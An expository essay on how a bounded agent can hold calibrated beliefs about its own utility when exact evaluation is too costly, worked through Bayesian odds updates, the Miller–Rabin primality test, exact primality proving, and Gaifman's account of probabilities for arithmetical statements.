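# Estimating one's own utility when exact evaluation costs too much

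## How an agent can be unsure what it values

A utility function assigns each outcome a number for how much an agent values it. In decision theory, the study of how agents should choose, the agent calculates each option's expected utility by multiplying the utility of every possible outcome by that outcome's probability and adding up the results. The standard advice is to take the option with the highest expected utility.

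In the usual illustration, found in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, a person planning a long walk wonders whether to bring an umbrella. Suppose she assigns a utility of 10 to a dry walk with free hands, 8 to a dry walk carrying the umbrella, 6 to a wet walk under the umbrella, and 0 to getting soaked. If the chance of rain is 40%, bringing the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 8 = 7.2, and leaving it behind has 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 10 = 6. So she should bring it, though she should leave it at home if the chance of rain is below 25%.

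The walker is unsure only about the weather. She can easily assign a utility to getting soaked. But a utility function is a rule, and applying it can take a long calculation. In that case, an agent can know the complete rule and the complete outcome and still not know the outcome's utility. A bounded agent, meaning one with limited time, memory and computing power, may never finish the calculation.

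### Three things an agent may not know

An agent that cannot assign a utility to an option may not know the relevant facts, may not have calculated what its utility function gives for the facts it knows, or may not know the utility function itself.

*Moral uncertainty*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and his co-writers, gives an example of missing input. An agent values eating cake at 8 in worlds where Lee Harvey Oswald shot John F. Kennedy, and at 10 in worlds where Kennedy shot Oswald. The entry describes the agent's utility function as uncertain, with two candidate functions and a "meta-utility function" that determines which one applies in which world. The agent knows the meta-utility function but not who shot whom, so it has a reason to read some history, though reading can't make it absolutely sure. Meanwhile, it can act on an average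 of the two values, weighted by their probabilities. If it is 95% confident that Oswald shot Kennedy, cake has an expected utility of 0.95 × 8 + 0.05 × 10 = 8.1, so the agent should prefer a pie worth 9.

In *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Schwarz offers his readers £100 for the prime factors of 82,717, with ten seconds to answer. A reader need only say "181 and 457". She knows the number, knows how to multiply, and wants the money, but she cannot tell which of the many possible answers is worth £100. Chess poses the same problem on a larger scale. As Schwarz recounts, Ernst Zermelo proved in 1913 that either White has a winning strategy, or Black has one, or each side can force a draw. Two ideal reasoners who cared only about winning would therefore agree to a draw, or one would resign, before the first move. Real players know the rules just as well, but they play because they cannot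 work out which of the three cases holds.

This is ignorance of output, more generally called logical uncertainty. The agent is unsure about something that logic or arithmetic already fixes but that it has not worked out. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes an extreme case, in which an agent knows for certain the one true mathematical description of its universe but is unsure about most of what follows from it.

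An agent may also be unsure what it values because it doesn't know the rule that defines its utility. The essay *Value uncertainty* treats this as a curve-fitting problem, in which several sets of values fit the same behaviour. Someone who keeps smoking may value cigarettes above extra years of life, or may not know that smoking shortens life. Kasparov's loss to the chess computer Deep Blue is consistent with his wanting to lose. A person who tries to infer her own values from her behaviour faces the same problem. Further calculation won't help her, because she has no formula to evaluate.

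Other writers classify uncertainty about values differently, and their categories tend to leave out the case where an agent doesn't know what its own rule outputs. *Types of uncertainty* uses "ethical uncertainty" for an agent that cannot assign precise utilities to consequences. That seems to cover both an agent with no rule and an agent whose rule is too slow to run, although only the second would be helped by a faster computer. Kaj Sotala's *Three kinds of moral uncertainty* separates uncertainty about how best to describe one's values, uncertainty about whether one would revise them on learning more, and conflict between value systems held at the same time. A commenter suggested that "not finished computing" would be a better name for the conflict. Sotala doubted it, because the name implies that the conflict will eventually end, and he suspected that some conflicts never do. His objection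 is fair, because if a conflict never ends, there is no output for the agent to be unsure of.

These kinds of uncertainty can overlap. If a person's real values are whatever she would hold after some long process of idealised reflection, then she doesn't know the rule because she hasn't finished a computation, and *Value uncertainty* acknowledges that limited computing power may make the result unattainable.

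### A computation in the place of an observation

In Yudkowsky's account, an agent's uncertainty about its utility acts as uncertainty only if some conceivable observation could resolve it. Suppose someone flips a fair quantum coin inside a sealed box and then destroys the coin. The agent's true utility function is U₁ if the coin came up heads and U₂ if it came up tails. If the agent thinks it can never find out which, it will behave exactly as if it were certain that its utility function was 0.5·U₁ + 0.5·U₂. If cake is worth 8 under U₁ and 10 under U₂, the agent will always treat cake as worth 9, because nothing it could observe would shift the weights.

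The coin example is a special case. According to *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain*, any Bayesian agent that expects no further evidence about its utility function acts on the average of the candidate functions, weighted by its confidence in each, no matter how uncertain it is. Its uncertainty changes its behaviour only when it expects to learn more. The essay measures this by expected information gain, which is roughly how much the agent expects its later beliefs to differ from its present ones.

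An agent that doesn't know an output seems to fail Yudkowsky's condition, because it already has the rule and the input and needs no more information from the world. But it can learn the output by calculating it, just as it could learn a fact by making an observation.

Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, gives the best account of why the comparison holds. Building on a 1967 paper by Ian Hacking, he calls a world "personally possible" for someone if she has not yet ruled it out by experience, testimony, reasoning or any other means. Seeing a goat in front of her rules out the worlds with no goat there. Completing a truth table for a formula rules out the worlds where the formula is false, including worlds that were never logically possible. Both reduce the set of worlds that are possible for her, although the information comes from different sources. A computation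 can therefore play the role that Yudkowsky gives to an observation. By the same reasoning, an agent that could never run any calculation bearing on the answer is in the same position as the agent with the exploded coin, and can only act on its average.

### One update in odds form

Exact evaluation means carrying out the full computation that determines an option's utility. An agent might instead use a probabilistic test, a quick computation that involves random choices and gives evidence about that utility but doesn't always settle it.

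A designer offers an agent a floor of a million tiles. The agent has a formula that gives each tile's colour from its number. It values a mostly white floor at 10 and a mostly black one at 0. It could instead choose a plain floor, which it values at 5. The designer guarantees that the formula makes either 80% of the tiles white or 20%, but doesn't reveal which. Working out the colour of one tile takes a second. To be certain, the agent would have to find 200,001 tiles of the same colour, which would take more than two days.

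Suppose two thirds of this designer's earlier floors turned out mostly black. The agent's prior odds, before any test, are then 1 : 2 on "mostly white" against "mostly black". This gives "mostly white" a probability of one third, so the designer's floor is worth 10/3, or about 3.3, which is less than the plain floor's 5. With no more information, the agent should take the plain floor.

Now it picks a tile number at random and computes the colour. The tile is white. That result has a probability of 80% if the floor is mostly white and 20% if it is mostly black, so it is four times as probable on one hypothesis as on the other. This factor, 4 : 1, is the likelihood ratio. By Bayes' rule the posterior odds, the odds after the test, are the prior odds times the likelihood ratio:

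(1 : 2) × (4 : 1) = (4 : 2) = (2 : 1)

After one second of work, the probability of a mostly white floor is two thirds and the expected utility is about 6.7, so the agent should reverse its decision and switch to the designer's floor. If the tile had been black, the likelihood ratio would have been 1 : 4, the posterior odds 1 : 8, and the floor's expected utility about 1.1. Only the ratio of the likelihoods matters because, as Arbital's *Bayes' rule* points out, multiplying both by the same constant doesn't change the final odds.

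The agent cannot know in advance whether the test will raise or lower its probability. It expects a white tile with probability 1/3 × 0.8 + 2/3 × 0.2 = 0.4. Its probability after the test, averaged over both results, is 0.4 × 2/3 + 0.6 × 1/9 = 1/3, the same as before the test. If the average were different, the agent's own beliefs would imply that its starting probability was wrong.

The formula is deterministic, so the 80% and 20% likelihoods come from the agent's random choice of a tile, and the agent can calculate them by counting. If it had checked tiles 1, 2 and 3 in order, it could not have relied on those figures, because the formula might put all the black tiles at the start.

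A commenter on *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain* objected that the probability of an observation given a utility function is "arbitrary and not a fact about the world", so nobody can make sure of getting it right. That seems correct for an agent that does not know its rule and guesses at its values from its behaviour. The objection does not apply to the tiles, where the agent knows the rule and does the sampling.

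### Why standard probability theory forbids the starting odds

The prior is harder to defend than the likelihoods. The agent knows the formula, which together with arithmetic entails the colour of every tile. So the agent's knowledge entails one of the two hypotheses and contradicts the other.

Bayesian theory normally requires a person's credences, or degrees of belief, to obey three rules, which Pettigrew lists: credence 1 in every logical truth, credence 0 in every logical falsehood, and a credence in "A or B" equal to the credence in A plus the credence in B minus the credence in both together. An agent that obeys them is logically omniscient, which means that it is certain of every logical truth and never less confident of a consequence than of the belief it follows from. The rules also constrain beliefs that are only nearly certain. Schwarz sets an exercise to show that if two propositions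 each have a probability above 0.99 and together entail a third, the third has a probability above 0.98, because it can be false only if one of the other two is, and each is false with a probability below 0.01. By these rules, a reader who is sure of her multiplication tables should also be sure of the product of 181 and 457, but she isn't.

So for the tiles the only permissible prior odds are 1 : 0 and 0 : 1. No test can change them, since (1 : 0) × (4 : 1) is still 1 : 0. Schwarz remarks that agents who fit the ideal "have no need to calculate anything", because they are already certain of whatever their evidence entails. Abram Demski's *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* applies this to values. If utility is a function of possible worlds, then an agent that has taken in all the information about a world cannot still be unsure of that world's utility. The theory therefore cannot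 describe a bounded agent that knows what the floor is like but not what it is worth.

A Dutch book argument supports the rule against such an agent. A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss, and philosophers count openness to one as a sign of irrationality. Suppose the floor is mostly white. An agent with a credence of two thirds in "mostly black" will pay £6 for a bet that returns £10 if the floor is mostly black. Given the formula, the agent loses the £6 in every logically possible world.

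Pettigrew, again following Hacking, replies that the argument relies on the wrong set of possible worlds. The loss is certain only to someone who has already done the computation. On his view, being rational means doing the best one can with limited resources and from a limited perspective, and for all the agent knows, the floor could still be mostly black. He gives the example of a first-year logic student who has to test the formula ((p → q) → p) → p with a truth table. She starts out uncertain and grows more confident as each of the four rows comes out true, and it would be strange to call her irrational. This seems right, and it is enough to permit the agent's odds of 1 : 2.

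The agent must still choose its odds, which is harder when it is unsure about mathematics. Demski and Garrabrant explain that, by an extension of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, no computable assignment of probabilities is consistent with a sufficiently rich mathematical theory. An agent could use an inconsistent assignment and correct it with each new proof, but its beliefs would then swing wildly instead of settling on reasonable estimates. There are general proposals for giving arithmetical statements probabilities despite this, but Demski and Garrabrant also mention a more modest option, which is to restrict the domain and craft a sensible prior for it. The tiled floor is restricted in this way, with two hypotheses and a record of earlier floors to set the odds. It also meets their other requirement, that each hypothesis come with definite probabilities for what the agent might observe.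 An agent that can't work out what a hypothesis implies for its test doesn't know how much credit to give the hypothesis when the result comes in. The designer's guarantee supplied those probabilities for the floor, but most things an agent might value come without such a guarantee.

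## Valuing prime numbers: evidence from a randomised primality test

Arithmetic provides a guarantee like the floor designer's for prime numbers, which are the whole numbers above 1 divisible only by 1 and themselves. Yudkowsky's *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* (2008) describes the Pebblesorters, a fictional species that cares about little besides building "correct" heaps of pebbles and scattering incorrect ones. The Pebblesorters can't explain what makes a heap correct, but a reader may notice that the heaps they settle on all have a prime number of pebbles.

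Their early heaps were small, with counts like 23 or 29. Then a leader called Biko proclaimed a heap of 91 correct, and his people took centuries to work out that it wasn't (91 = 7 × 13). Much later, two countries fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1,957. The war ended when a philosopher put a heap of 19 next to a heap of 103. Since 19 × 103 = 1,957, the disputed heap is composite, meaning it is a product of smaller numbers. Finding the two factors is hard, but once someone has found them, anyone can check them with a single multiplication.

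The Pebblesorters in the story don't know their own rule, but suppose an agent shares their values and knows that "correct" means "prime". It evaluates plans for heaps, each of which states a number of pebbles, because nobody could collect heaps of the sizes that matter here. Someone hands it a plan for a heap of about 2^1000 pebbles, a number with 302 digits. The obvious way to evaluate the plan exactly is to divide that number by every whole number from 2 up to its square root. *PRIMES is in P* (Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena, 2004) traces this method back to the ancient Greeks and notes that it is slow. Here it could take about 2^500 divisions, or 3 × 10^150, which no computer could ever finish.

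### The Miller–Rabin test

A much cheaper test comes from the computer scientists Gary Miller and Michael Rabin. Miller's version, from 1975, involved no random choices, but its correctness depended on an extended form of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of primes. Rabin soon removed that dependence by choosing numbers at random. To test an odd number n, the agent does the following:

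1. Subtract 1 from n and keep halving until the result is odd. This gives n − 1 = 2^s × d, where d is odd and s is the number of halvings.
2. Pick a number a, called the base, at random from 2 to n − 2.
3. Find the remainder of a^d on division by n. If it is 1 or n − 1, n passes.
4. Otherwise, square the remainder, divide by n again and keep the new remainder. Do this up to s − 1 times. If n − 1 turns up, n passes.
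5. If n − 1 never turns up, n is composite.

The agent can avoid writing out the enormous number a^d by building up the power through repeated squaring and taking the remainder at every step. Testing a 1,000-bit number (one with 1,000 binary digits) therefore takes about a thousand squarings and at most about as many other multiplications.

For a heap of 41, n − 1 = 40 = 2^3 × 5, so s is 3 and d is 5. With base 3, 3^5 = 243 leaves a remainder of 38. Squaring 38 leaves 9, and squaring 9 leaves 40, which is n − 1, so 41 passes. For the heap of 1,957, n − 1 = 2^2 × 489. With base 2, 2^489 leaves 711, and the one permitted squaring leaves 615. Neither is 1 or 1,956, so 1,957 is composite, and the agent has settled the war without finding the factors, 19 and 103.

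A prime passes the test with every base because of two facts. The first, Fermat's little theorem, is that a^(n − 1) leaves a remainder of 1 on division by n if n is prime and doesn't divide a. The second is that 1 has only two square roots modulo a prime. If x² leaves a remainder of 1, then n divides (x − 1)(x + 1), and a prime that divides a product must divide one of its factors, so the remainder of x is either 1 or n − 1. In the sequence a^d, a^(2d), a^(4d) and so on up to a^(n − 1), each power is the square of the one before, and for a prime n the last leaves a remainder of 1. Working backwards from that 1, the agent either finds remainders of 1 all the way to the start or comes to n − 1, and n passes in both cases.

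A test based on Fermat's theorem alone would be simpler but unreliable. Agrawal and colleagues point out that some composites, the Carmichael numbers, satisfy Fermat's condition for every base that shares no factor with them. The smallest is 561 = 3 × 11 × 17. A Carmichael number with only large factors passes the simpler test for almost every base, so even a long run of passes would not guarantee the agent any useful evidence. The Miller–Rabin test with base 2 shows that 561 is composite. The remainders are 263, 166, 67 and 1, so 67 is a square root of 1 modulo 561 other than 1 and 560, which would be impossible if 561 were prime.

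Some composites still pass with some bases. The smallest odd composite that passes with base 2 is 2,047 = 23 × 89. Here n − 1 = 2 × 1,023, so the agent checks only one remainder. Since 2^11 = 2,048 leaves 1 when divided by 2,047, and 1,023 is a multiple of 11, 2^1023 also leaves 1, and 2,047 passes. It fails with base 3, because 3^1023 leaves 1,565.

### How often a composite can pass

Rabin proved that for every odd composite n, at least three quarters of the possible bases show that it is composite. It is easier to prove that at least half do. The bases for which n passes the test, leaving aside any that share a factor with n, all lie in a proper subgroup, a smaller set that is closed under multiplication. The size of a subgroup divides the size of the whole group, so this subgroup contains at most half the bases.

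The proportion of bases that let a composite n pass varies greatly with n. Biko's 91 passes with 18 of its 90 bases, the heap of 1,957 with 18 of 1,956, and 2,047 with 242 of 2,046. These counts include 1 and n − 1, which always let n pass. Biko was unlucky, because 91 belongs to a family of numbers that come close to the worst case. Each is the product of two primes of the form 2m + 1 and 4m + 1, with m odd. For 91, m is 3. With m = 15, the product is 31 × 61 = 1,891, which passes with nearly 24% of its bases.

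The agent needs to choose the base at random for the same reason that it needed to choose the tile at random. If it always used base 2, it would accept the composite number 2,047 however often it repeated the test. If it draws each base independently at random, an odd composite has at most a 1 in 4 chance of passing each test, and at most a 1 in 4^k chance of passing k tests in a row.

This gives the agent slightly less information than it had with the tiles, where it knew both likelihoods exactly. Here it knows that a prime always passes, but it can't calculate the chance that a composite passes, because that depends on factors the agent doesn't know. Rabin's upper limit on that chance, which holds for every odd composite, is still enough to set a lower limit on the likelihood ratio.

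### From ten passes to a posterior

The agent can get its prior from the prime number theorem, which implies that near a large number n, about one number in ln n is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. The natural logarithm of 2^1000 is about 693, so if the agent treats the plan as a random number of its size, its prior odds on "prime" against "composite" are about 1 to 692.

Suppose the number passes ten tests. The probability of that result is 1 if the number is prime and at most 1/4^10, or 1 in 1,048,576, if it is composite. So the posterior odds are at least

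(1 : 692) × (1,048,576 : 1) ≈ 1,515 : 1

The agent can now be more than 99.9% confident that the heap is correct. It could become more confident by checking that the last digit is odd. Half of all numbers are even, and no even number of this size is prime, so the prior odds for an odd number are about 1 : 346 and the posterior odds are at least about 3,030 : 1. A single failed test would have shown that the heap is incorrect, regardless of how many tests it had passed, because a prime never fails and the likelihood ratio of a failure is therefore zero.

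The probability that a composite number passes the test k times is at most 1/4^k. The agent needs the probability that a number is composite given that it passed, which also depends on the prior. The philosopher Haim Gaifman has noted that treating 1/4^k as a bound on this second probability is a common mistake. *Lectures notes on number theory for computer science* (2026) makes the same distinction and uses Bayes' theorem to show that the second probability is at most (ln n − 1)/4^k. For the plan of 2^1000 pebbles and ten passes, that bound is about 1 in 1,515, nearly 700 times 1/4^10.

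Out of 693 million numbers of this size, about a million are prime, and all of those pass ten tests. The other 692 million are composite. Each has less than a one in a million chance of passing, but there are so many that about 660 would pass if each had the greatest possible chance. So up to about 660 of the million or so numbers that pass are composite.

### What the heap is worth

Suppose the agent values building to a correct plan at 10, building to an incorrect one at −90, and discarding the plan at 0. If p is the probability that the number is prime, building has an expected utility of 10p − 90(1 − p) = 100p − 90, so the agent should build only if p is above 90%. Because expected utility rises with p, the lowest p consistent with the evidence gives the lowest expected utility for building.

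| Passes | Least odds that the number is prime | Least probability | Least expected utility of building |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 : 692 | 0.14% | −89.9 |
| 1 | 4 : 692 | 0.57% | −89.4 |
| 2 | 16 : 692 | 2.3% | −87.7 |
| 5 | 1,024 : 692 | 59.7% | −30.3 |
| 6 | 4,096 : 692 | 85.5% | −4.5 |
| 7 | 16,384 : 692 | 95.9% | 5.9 |
| 10 | 1,048,576 : 692 | 99.93% | 9.9 |

An agent relying on these figures should reject the plan after six passes and build after seven. The discussion of the value of computation covers whether a seventh test is worth running. An agent that mistook 1/4^k for the probability that the number is composite would build after two passes. It would think the number at least 93.75% likely to be prime and the plan worth at least 3.75, but the test's guarantee is compatible with a probability of 2.3% and a value of −87.7.

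### Most composites hardly ever pass

The table is very pessimistic because it treats every composite as though it were as hard to expose as Biko's 91, when most are much easier. Damgård, Landrock and Pomerance (1993), in *Average case error estimates for the strong probable prime test*, worked out how much difference this makes. They considered a procedure that draws random odd k-bit numbers, gives each one t Miller–Rabin tests with random bases, and returns the first number that passes all t. They set upper bounds on the probability that this number is composite.

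This probability is already a posterior. It is conditional on the number having passed the tests and accounts for how rare primes are among the numbers drawn, so the agent has no further update to make. For 100-bit numbers and ten tests, the probability is at most 2^−44, or about 1 in 18 trillion. For 300-bit numbers and five tests, it is at most 2^−60. For 600-bit numbers and a single test, it is at most 2^−75, which is less than 1 in 10^22.

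Damgård and colleagues also give a formula for a single test, k² × 4^(2 − √k), that holds for numbers of any length. At 1,000 bits it gives a limit of about 1 in 680 billion. So if the agent's plan gives a randomly drawn 1,000-bit odd number, one pass justifies far more confidence than ten passes did in the table. The expected utility of building after that pass is within a billionth of 10. The formula is loose, so even this understates the confidence that one pass justifies. At 600 bits the formula gives about 1 in 100 million, compared with the limit of 2^−75 proved separately in the same paper.

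Before the test, odd numbers of this size have odds of about 1 to 346 of being prime. By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of a composite can be as low as 1 in 680 billion only if the average chance that an odd composite passes one test is below 1 in 200 trillion. The worst composites pass nearly a quarter of the time, but they are too rare to affect the average much. Damgård and colleagues describe which numbers these are and put an upper limit on how common they can be.

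The odds of 1,515 : 1 therefore awkwardly combine a prior based on drawing the plan's number at random with a likelihood based on every composite being the worst one possible. If the number was drawn at random, the agent should use the average-case limits and be much more confident. If it wasn't, the agent needs some other reason for a prior of 1 in 693. The worst-case likelihood matters most when somebody else chose the number and might have built a composite to pass the test.

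The common mistake does no harm when odd numbers are drawn at random. Damgård and colleagues showed that, for randomly drawn numbers of at least 51 bits, the probability that a number is composite after passing the test t times is at most 1/4^t. *Further investigations with the strong probable prime test* extended this to every length from 2 bits up. An agent that ignored its prior would therefore reach a true conclusion, but only because most composites are so easy to expose, a fact the agent did not use in its reasoning. With a different source of numbers, the same reasoning could lead it badly wrong.

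*Average Case Error Estimates of the Strong Lucas Test* (2023) proves similar average-case limits on error for another randomised primality test, the strong Lucas test. That test previously had only worst-case limits.

### The exact test of 2002

The obvious objection is that none of this is necessary, because an efficient exact test for primes, by Agrawal and colleagues, has existed since 2002. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of digits in the input. Trial division isn't efficient in this sense, because it takes about √n steps to test a number n. The 2002 test uses no random choices and depends on no unproved hypothesis, so an agent that runs it to the end has no uncertainty left about whether the number is prime.

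The test starts from an identity that, unlike Fermat's theorem, holds only for primes. If a shares no factor with n, then n is prime exactly when the coefficients of (X + a)^n and X^n + a leave the same remainders when divided by n. For example, (X + 1)^3 = X^3 + 3X^2 + 3X + 1. Since 3 divides both middle coefficients, this reduces to X^3 + 1, so 3 is prime. But (X + 1)^4 has middle coefficients of 4, 6 and 4, and 4 doesn't divide 6, so 4 is composite.

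Checking every coefficient takes even longer than trial division. Agrawal and colleagues shorten the work by comparing only the remainders when the two polynomials are divided by X^r − 1, for a suitable small number r. Some composites can pass this check for a few values of a. Their main result is a proof that if n passes for enough values of a, it must be a prime or a power of a prime, and powers are easy to detect separately. Both r and the number of values needed are small enough to keep the test efficient.

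An efficient test can still be too slow to use. If L is the number of binary digits in n, the running time of the 2004 version grows roughly as L^7.5. Hendrik Lenstra and Carl Pomerance later reduced this to about L^6. The practical choice for proving that a large number is prime is a different method, elliptic curve primality proving, whose fastest version is FastECPP. It makes random choices but ends with a certificate, a record that others can check more quickly than they could have produced it. According to *FastECPP over MPI* (Enge, 2024), the running time of FastECPP grows roughly as L^4 if some unproved assumptions hold, while a single probabilistic test takes roughly L^2.

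| Method | Result of a pass or completed proof | Growth of running time | Effect of doubling the number of digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Miller–Rabin test | Evidence that n is prime | L^2 | 4 times as long |
| FastECPP | Proof | L^4 | 16 times as long |
| Lenstra and Pomerance's version | Proof | L^6 | 64 times as long |
| Agrawal and colleagues' test | Proof | L^7.5 | About 180 times as long |

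These rates leave out smaller factors and don't show how long each method takes at any particular size, but practical experience supports the same conclusion. François Morain, in a paper on implementing FastECPP, wrote that all the known versions of the 2002 test were then too slow for large explicit numbers. *Dual Elliptic Primes and Applications to Cyclotomy Primality Proving* (2007) added that the test had "a serious space problem", and that any variation of it was unlikely to prove primes of more than about 500 digits soon. Those judgements are old, but Enge still recommended FastECPP for large general primes in 2024. He compared it with the fastest known relative of the 2002 test, a method that also uses random choices. The two take about the same time on a single processor, but FastECPP gains more from running on many.

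The objection is largely right for the plan of 2^1000 pebbles. Without parallel processing, Enge's program took 48 seconds to prove that the first number after 10^1000 to be prime is in fact prime, and that number has more than three times as many digits as the agent's. An agent with a minute to spare can therefore get a proof. But if the number was drawn at random and has passed one test, the chance that it is composite is below 1 in 680 billion, and catching a composite would save 90 units of utility. A proof is then worth less than a billionth of a unit, so the agent should skip it if it has almost any other use for the minute.

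For very large numbers, most agents would have to act on a posterior even though an efficient exact test exists, because few could devote centuries of processor time to each plan they consider. The same program took 510 minutes for a number of about 5,000 digits, and Enge expected one of about 10,000 digits to take close to a week. His record at the time was the number written as 86,453 ones in a row. Finding the main steps of that proof took 383 years of processor time, spread over as many as 2,639 cores, and completing it took about 25 more. Checking the certificate took 48 hours on a machine with 96 cores. *Primality record with ECPP* reports a later proof, by Enge and Paul Underwood, for 109,297 ones.

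The exact method also depends on the randomised test. FastECPP proves that a number is prime by repeatedly reducing the question to a smaller number. It must find a suitable prime at each step, and Enge's program finds candidates with Miller–Rabin tests. In the first step of the proof for the 86,453-digit number, it tested 3,405 numbers before one passed. A number that passes is only probably prime at that point, but the program bases the next stage of a long computation on it, and the rest of the proof then confirms that it is prime.

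## Valuing one named number: can a settled fact of arithmetic have a probability?

The agent with the plan for 2^1000 pebbles had a prior because it treated the number as a random draw from numbers of that size. Now it receives a plan for a heap of exactly 2^400 − 593 pebbles, a 121-digit number that nobody drew at random. Haim Gaifman uses this number as an example in *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements* (2004).

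Enge's program took 48 seconds to prove that a number of about 1,000 digits is prime, so an agent with a computer could get a proof of whether 2^400 − 593 is prime. Suppose, though, that the agent has time for only ten Miller–Rabin tests, and the number passes all ten. The random choice of bases gives a probability only for the passes: if the number is composite, the chance of ten passes was at most 1 in 1,048,576. To conclude that the number is probably prime, the agent also needs a prior. It isn't obvious what a prior for one fixed number could be about, since the number either is prime or isn't, and repeating the question never changes the answer.

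### Possible until ruled out

Hacking's *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (1967), which Pettigrew builds on, opens with a problem from the statistician Leonard Savage. Someone has to bet on a remote digit of π. If she strictly follows the theory of personal probability, she must compute the digit first, even if the computation costs more than the prize is worth.

Hacking's answer is personal possibility, a notion Pettigrew adopted from him. Every digit remains possible for a person until she has ruled it out. Lingamneni (2013), in *Against the Possibility of a Formal Account of Rationality*, explains that Hacking models all reasoning as repeated steps of modus ponens (from p and "if p then q", infer q) and charges a fixed price, originally 25 cents, for each step. A person should carry out a computation if knowing its result would raise her expected utility by at least the total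 price of the steps. If naming the digit of π correctly pays $10, a blind guess is worth $1 and knowing the digit is worth $10, so she should pay up to $9 for the computation, which is enough for 36 steps.

Lingamneni more or less agrees with this but doubts that anyone can make it precise. Thinking rarely carries a fixed penalty per step. More often, a person can think without penalty until a deadline, after which the answer is useless. They also have to know how long the computation will take, and for many hard problems nobody can reliably predict that.

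Another difficulty is that probabilities constrained only by what the agent has worked out so far have very little structure. An agent could see a number fail a primality test and still think it probably prime, because it hadn't yet combined that result with the theorem that primes never fail. Gaifman wanted more structure, so in his account the agent keeps all its rules of inference but applies them only to a limited set of sentences.

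### Gaifman's finite set of sentences

Gaifman begins with a finite set of sentences, P. For the heap, P might contain "2^400 − 593 is prime", some sentences about which base the agent draws and whether the number passes the test with that base, and a few theorems about the test. Only proofs whose every line belongs to P constrain the agent's probabilities. These proofs show that some sentences in P imply others, and sentences that imply each other count as one. The result is a small Boolean algebra, called the local algebra, in which "and", "or" and "not" obey their usual laws. The agent's probabilities have to be coherent on it, so a sentence can't be more probable than something it locally implies, and the probabilities of exclusive alternatives add up.

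In a small example, P contains "n is prime", "n passes the test", and the theorem that n passes if it is prime. There are four ways of marking the first two sentences true or false, and the theorem rules out the one where n is prime and fails. The agent can divide its probability among the other three, for example 1% to "prime and passes", 24% to "composite and passes", and 75% to "composite and fails". If it then runs the test and n passes, it drops the third possibility and rescales the other two, so the probability that n is prime rises from 1% to 1/25, or 4%.

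Arithmetic allows only one of those three possibilities. But a proof of which one would have to use sentences that aren't in P, so all three are open on the local algebra.

The 24% and the 75% depend on the random draw of the base and Rabin's limit for composites. When P includes sentences about both, the agent can treat a test result as ordinary evidence and condition on it as it would on the colour of a tile.

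An agent that gains time can move to a larger set of sentences. The larger set contains more proofs, and one of them may rule out a possibility to which the agent had given most of its probability. The agent wasn't being irrational earlier, since it obeyed every constraint it could apply within the smaller set.

None of this supports the 1%. The agent could have started from 50% or one in a billion and been just as coherent on the same local algebra.

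### A thousand stones

Gaifman argues that an unfinished calculation should be treated like a measurement that nobody has made. In his example, 20 of 1,000 stones are of the type someone wants, and a test can identify them. If the test is cheap, she should use it. If it is too expensive, she has to choose without it, and the probability that a given stone is of the wanted type is 2%. Few people would object that this probability is meaningless because every stone already has its type.

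Suppose that each stone has a number inscribed on it, and that the wanted stones are those whose numbers have a certain arithmetical property. She can read the number, which together with arithmetic entails the stone's type. But if working out the property takes as much effort as the physical test did, she is no better placed than before and should still act on the 2% figure.

Suppose a wanted stone is worth £100, the others are worth nothing, and a stone picked at random costs £1. If she buys one untested, her average gain is 2% of £100 less the £1 price, or £1. If she tests it first and buys only when the result is good, her average gain is 2% of £99, or £1.98, less the cost of the test. So the test is worth having only if it costs less than 98p, whether she spends the money on a chemical assay or on computer time.

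The example of the inscribed stones conflicts with the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's requirement of total evidence, which says that a person judging how probable a hypothesis is must take account of all the evidence she has. The woman with the inscribed stone has evidence that settles the question, and she sets it aside. Gaifman permits this when the evidence takes too much effort to process. Carnap's requirement makes good sense for an ideal reasoner, who can work out what the evidence implies without effort, but anyone else can have evidence without being able to use it.

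The permission has to be narrow, though. Suppose that the wanted numbers are large primes and that half of the thousand inscriptions are even. All 20 primes are then among the 500 odd numbers, so checking a number's last digit changes its probability of being prime from 2% to 4% if it is odd, or to zero if it is even. That check takes almost no work, so she has no excuse for skipping it. She can stop calculating because the work is too great, but not because she dislikes where the answer is heading.

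### Which pile does the number come from?

The stones came in a pile, and somebody had counted the good ones, but the agent must decide for itself which other numbers to group 2^400 − 593 with. The natural logarithm of 2^400 is about 277, so about 1 in 277 numbers of this size is prime. But the agent can see that the number is odd, and a few quick divisions show that no prime up to 13 divides it. Each of these facts puts the number in a narrower class with a higher share of primes.

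| Class of numbers near 2^400 | Share that are prime | Least odds on "prime" after ten passes |
|---|---|---|
| All whole numbers | 1 in 277 | About 3,800 : 1 |
| Odd numbers | 1 in 139 | About 7,600 : 1 |
| Not divisible by 2, 3 or 5 | 1 in 74 | About 14,400 : 1 |
| Not divisible by any prime up to 13 | 1 in 53 | About 20,100 : 1 |

The choice hardly matters. If the agent values the heap as before, at 10 if the number is prime and −90 if it isn't, building is worth at least 9.97 on every row. Moving from the first row to the third raises the odds by less than one more pass would. An agent that began at one in a million would need only ten more passes to reach odds of about a million to one.

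In the 1970s, Rabin's test picked out this number as the largest prime below 2^400. Most numbers printed in papers about primality testing are probably prime, so an agent that knows this history can reasonably start with a probability much higher than 1 in 53. It should not count the same tests twice, once in setting that starting probability and again as new evidence.

When the evidence is weaker, the decision depends on which class of numbers the estimate is based on. Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, imagines a walk through a city with a friend. A car passes with the number 7614829 on its plate, and the friend offers odds of 10 to 1 that the number is composite. About 6% of numbers of this size are prime. The walker notices that the number isn't divisible by 2, 3 or 5, so multiplies 6% by 2, 3/2 and 5/4 to get about 22% (nearly 24% without the rounding). Betting £1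 that the number is prime then has an expected gain of 0.22 × £10 − 0.78 × £1 = £1.42. The walker accepts the bet and loses, because 7614829 = 271 × 28099. A walker who had used the 6% would have turned the bet down.

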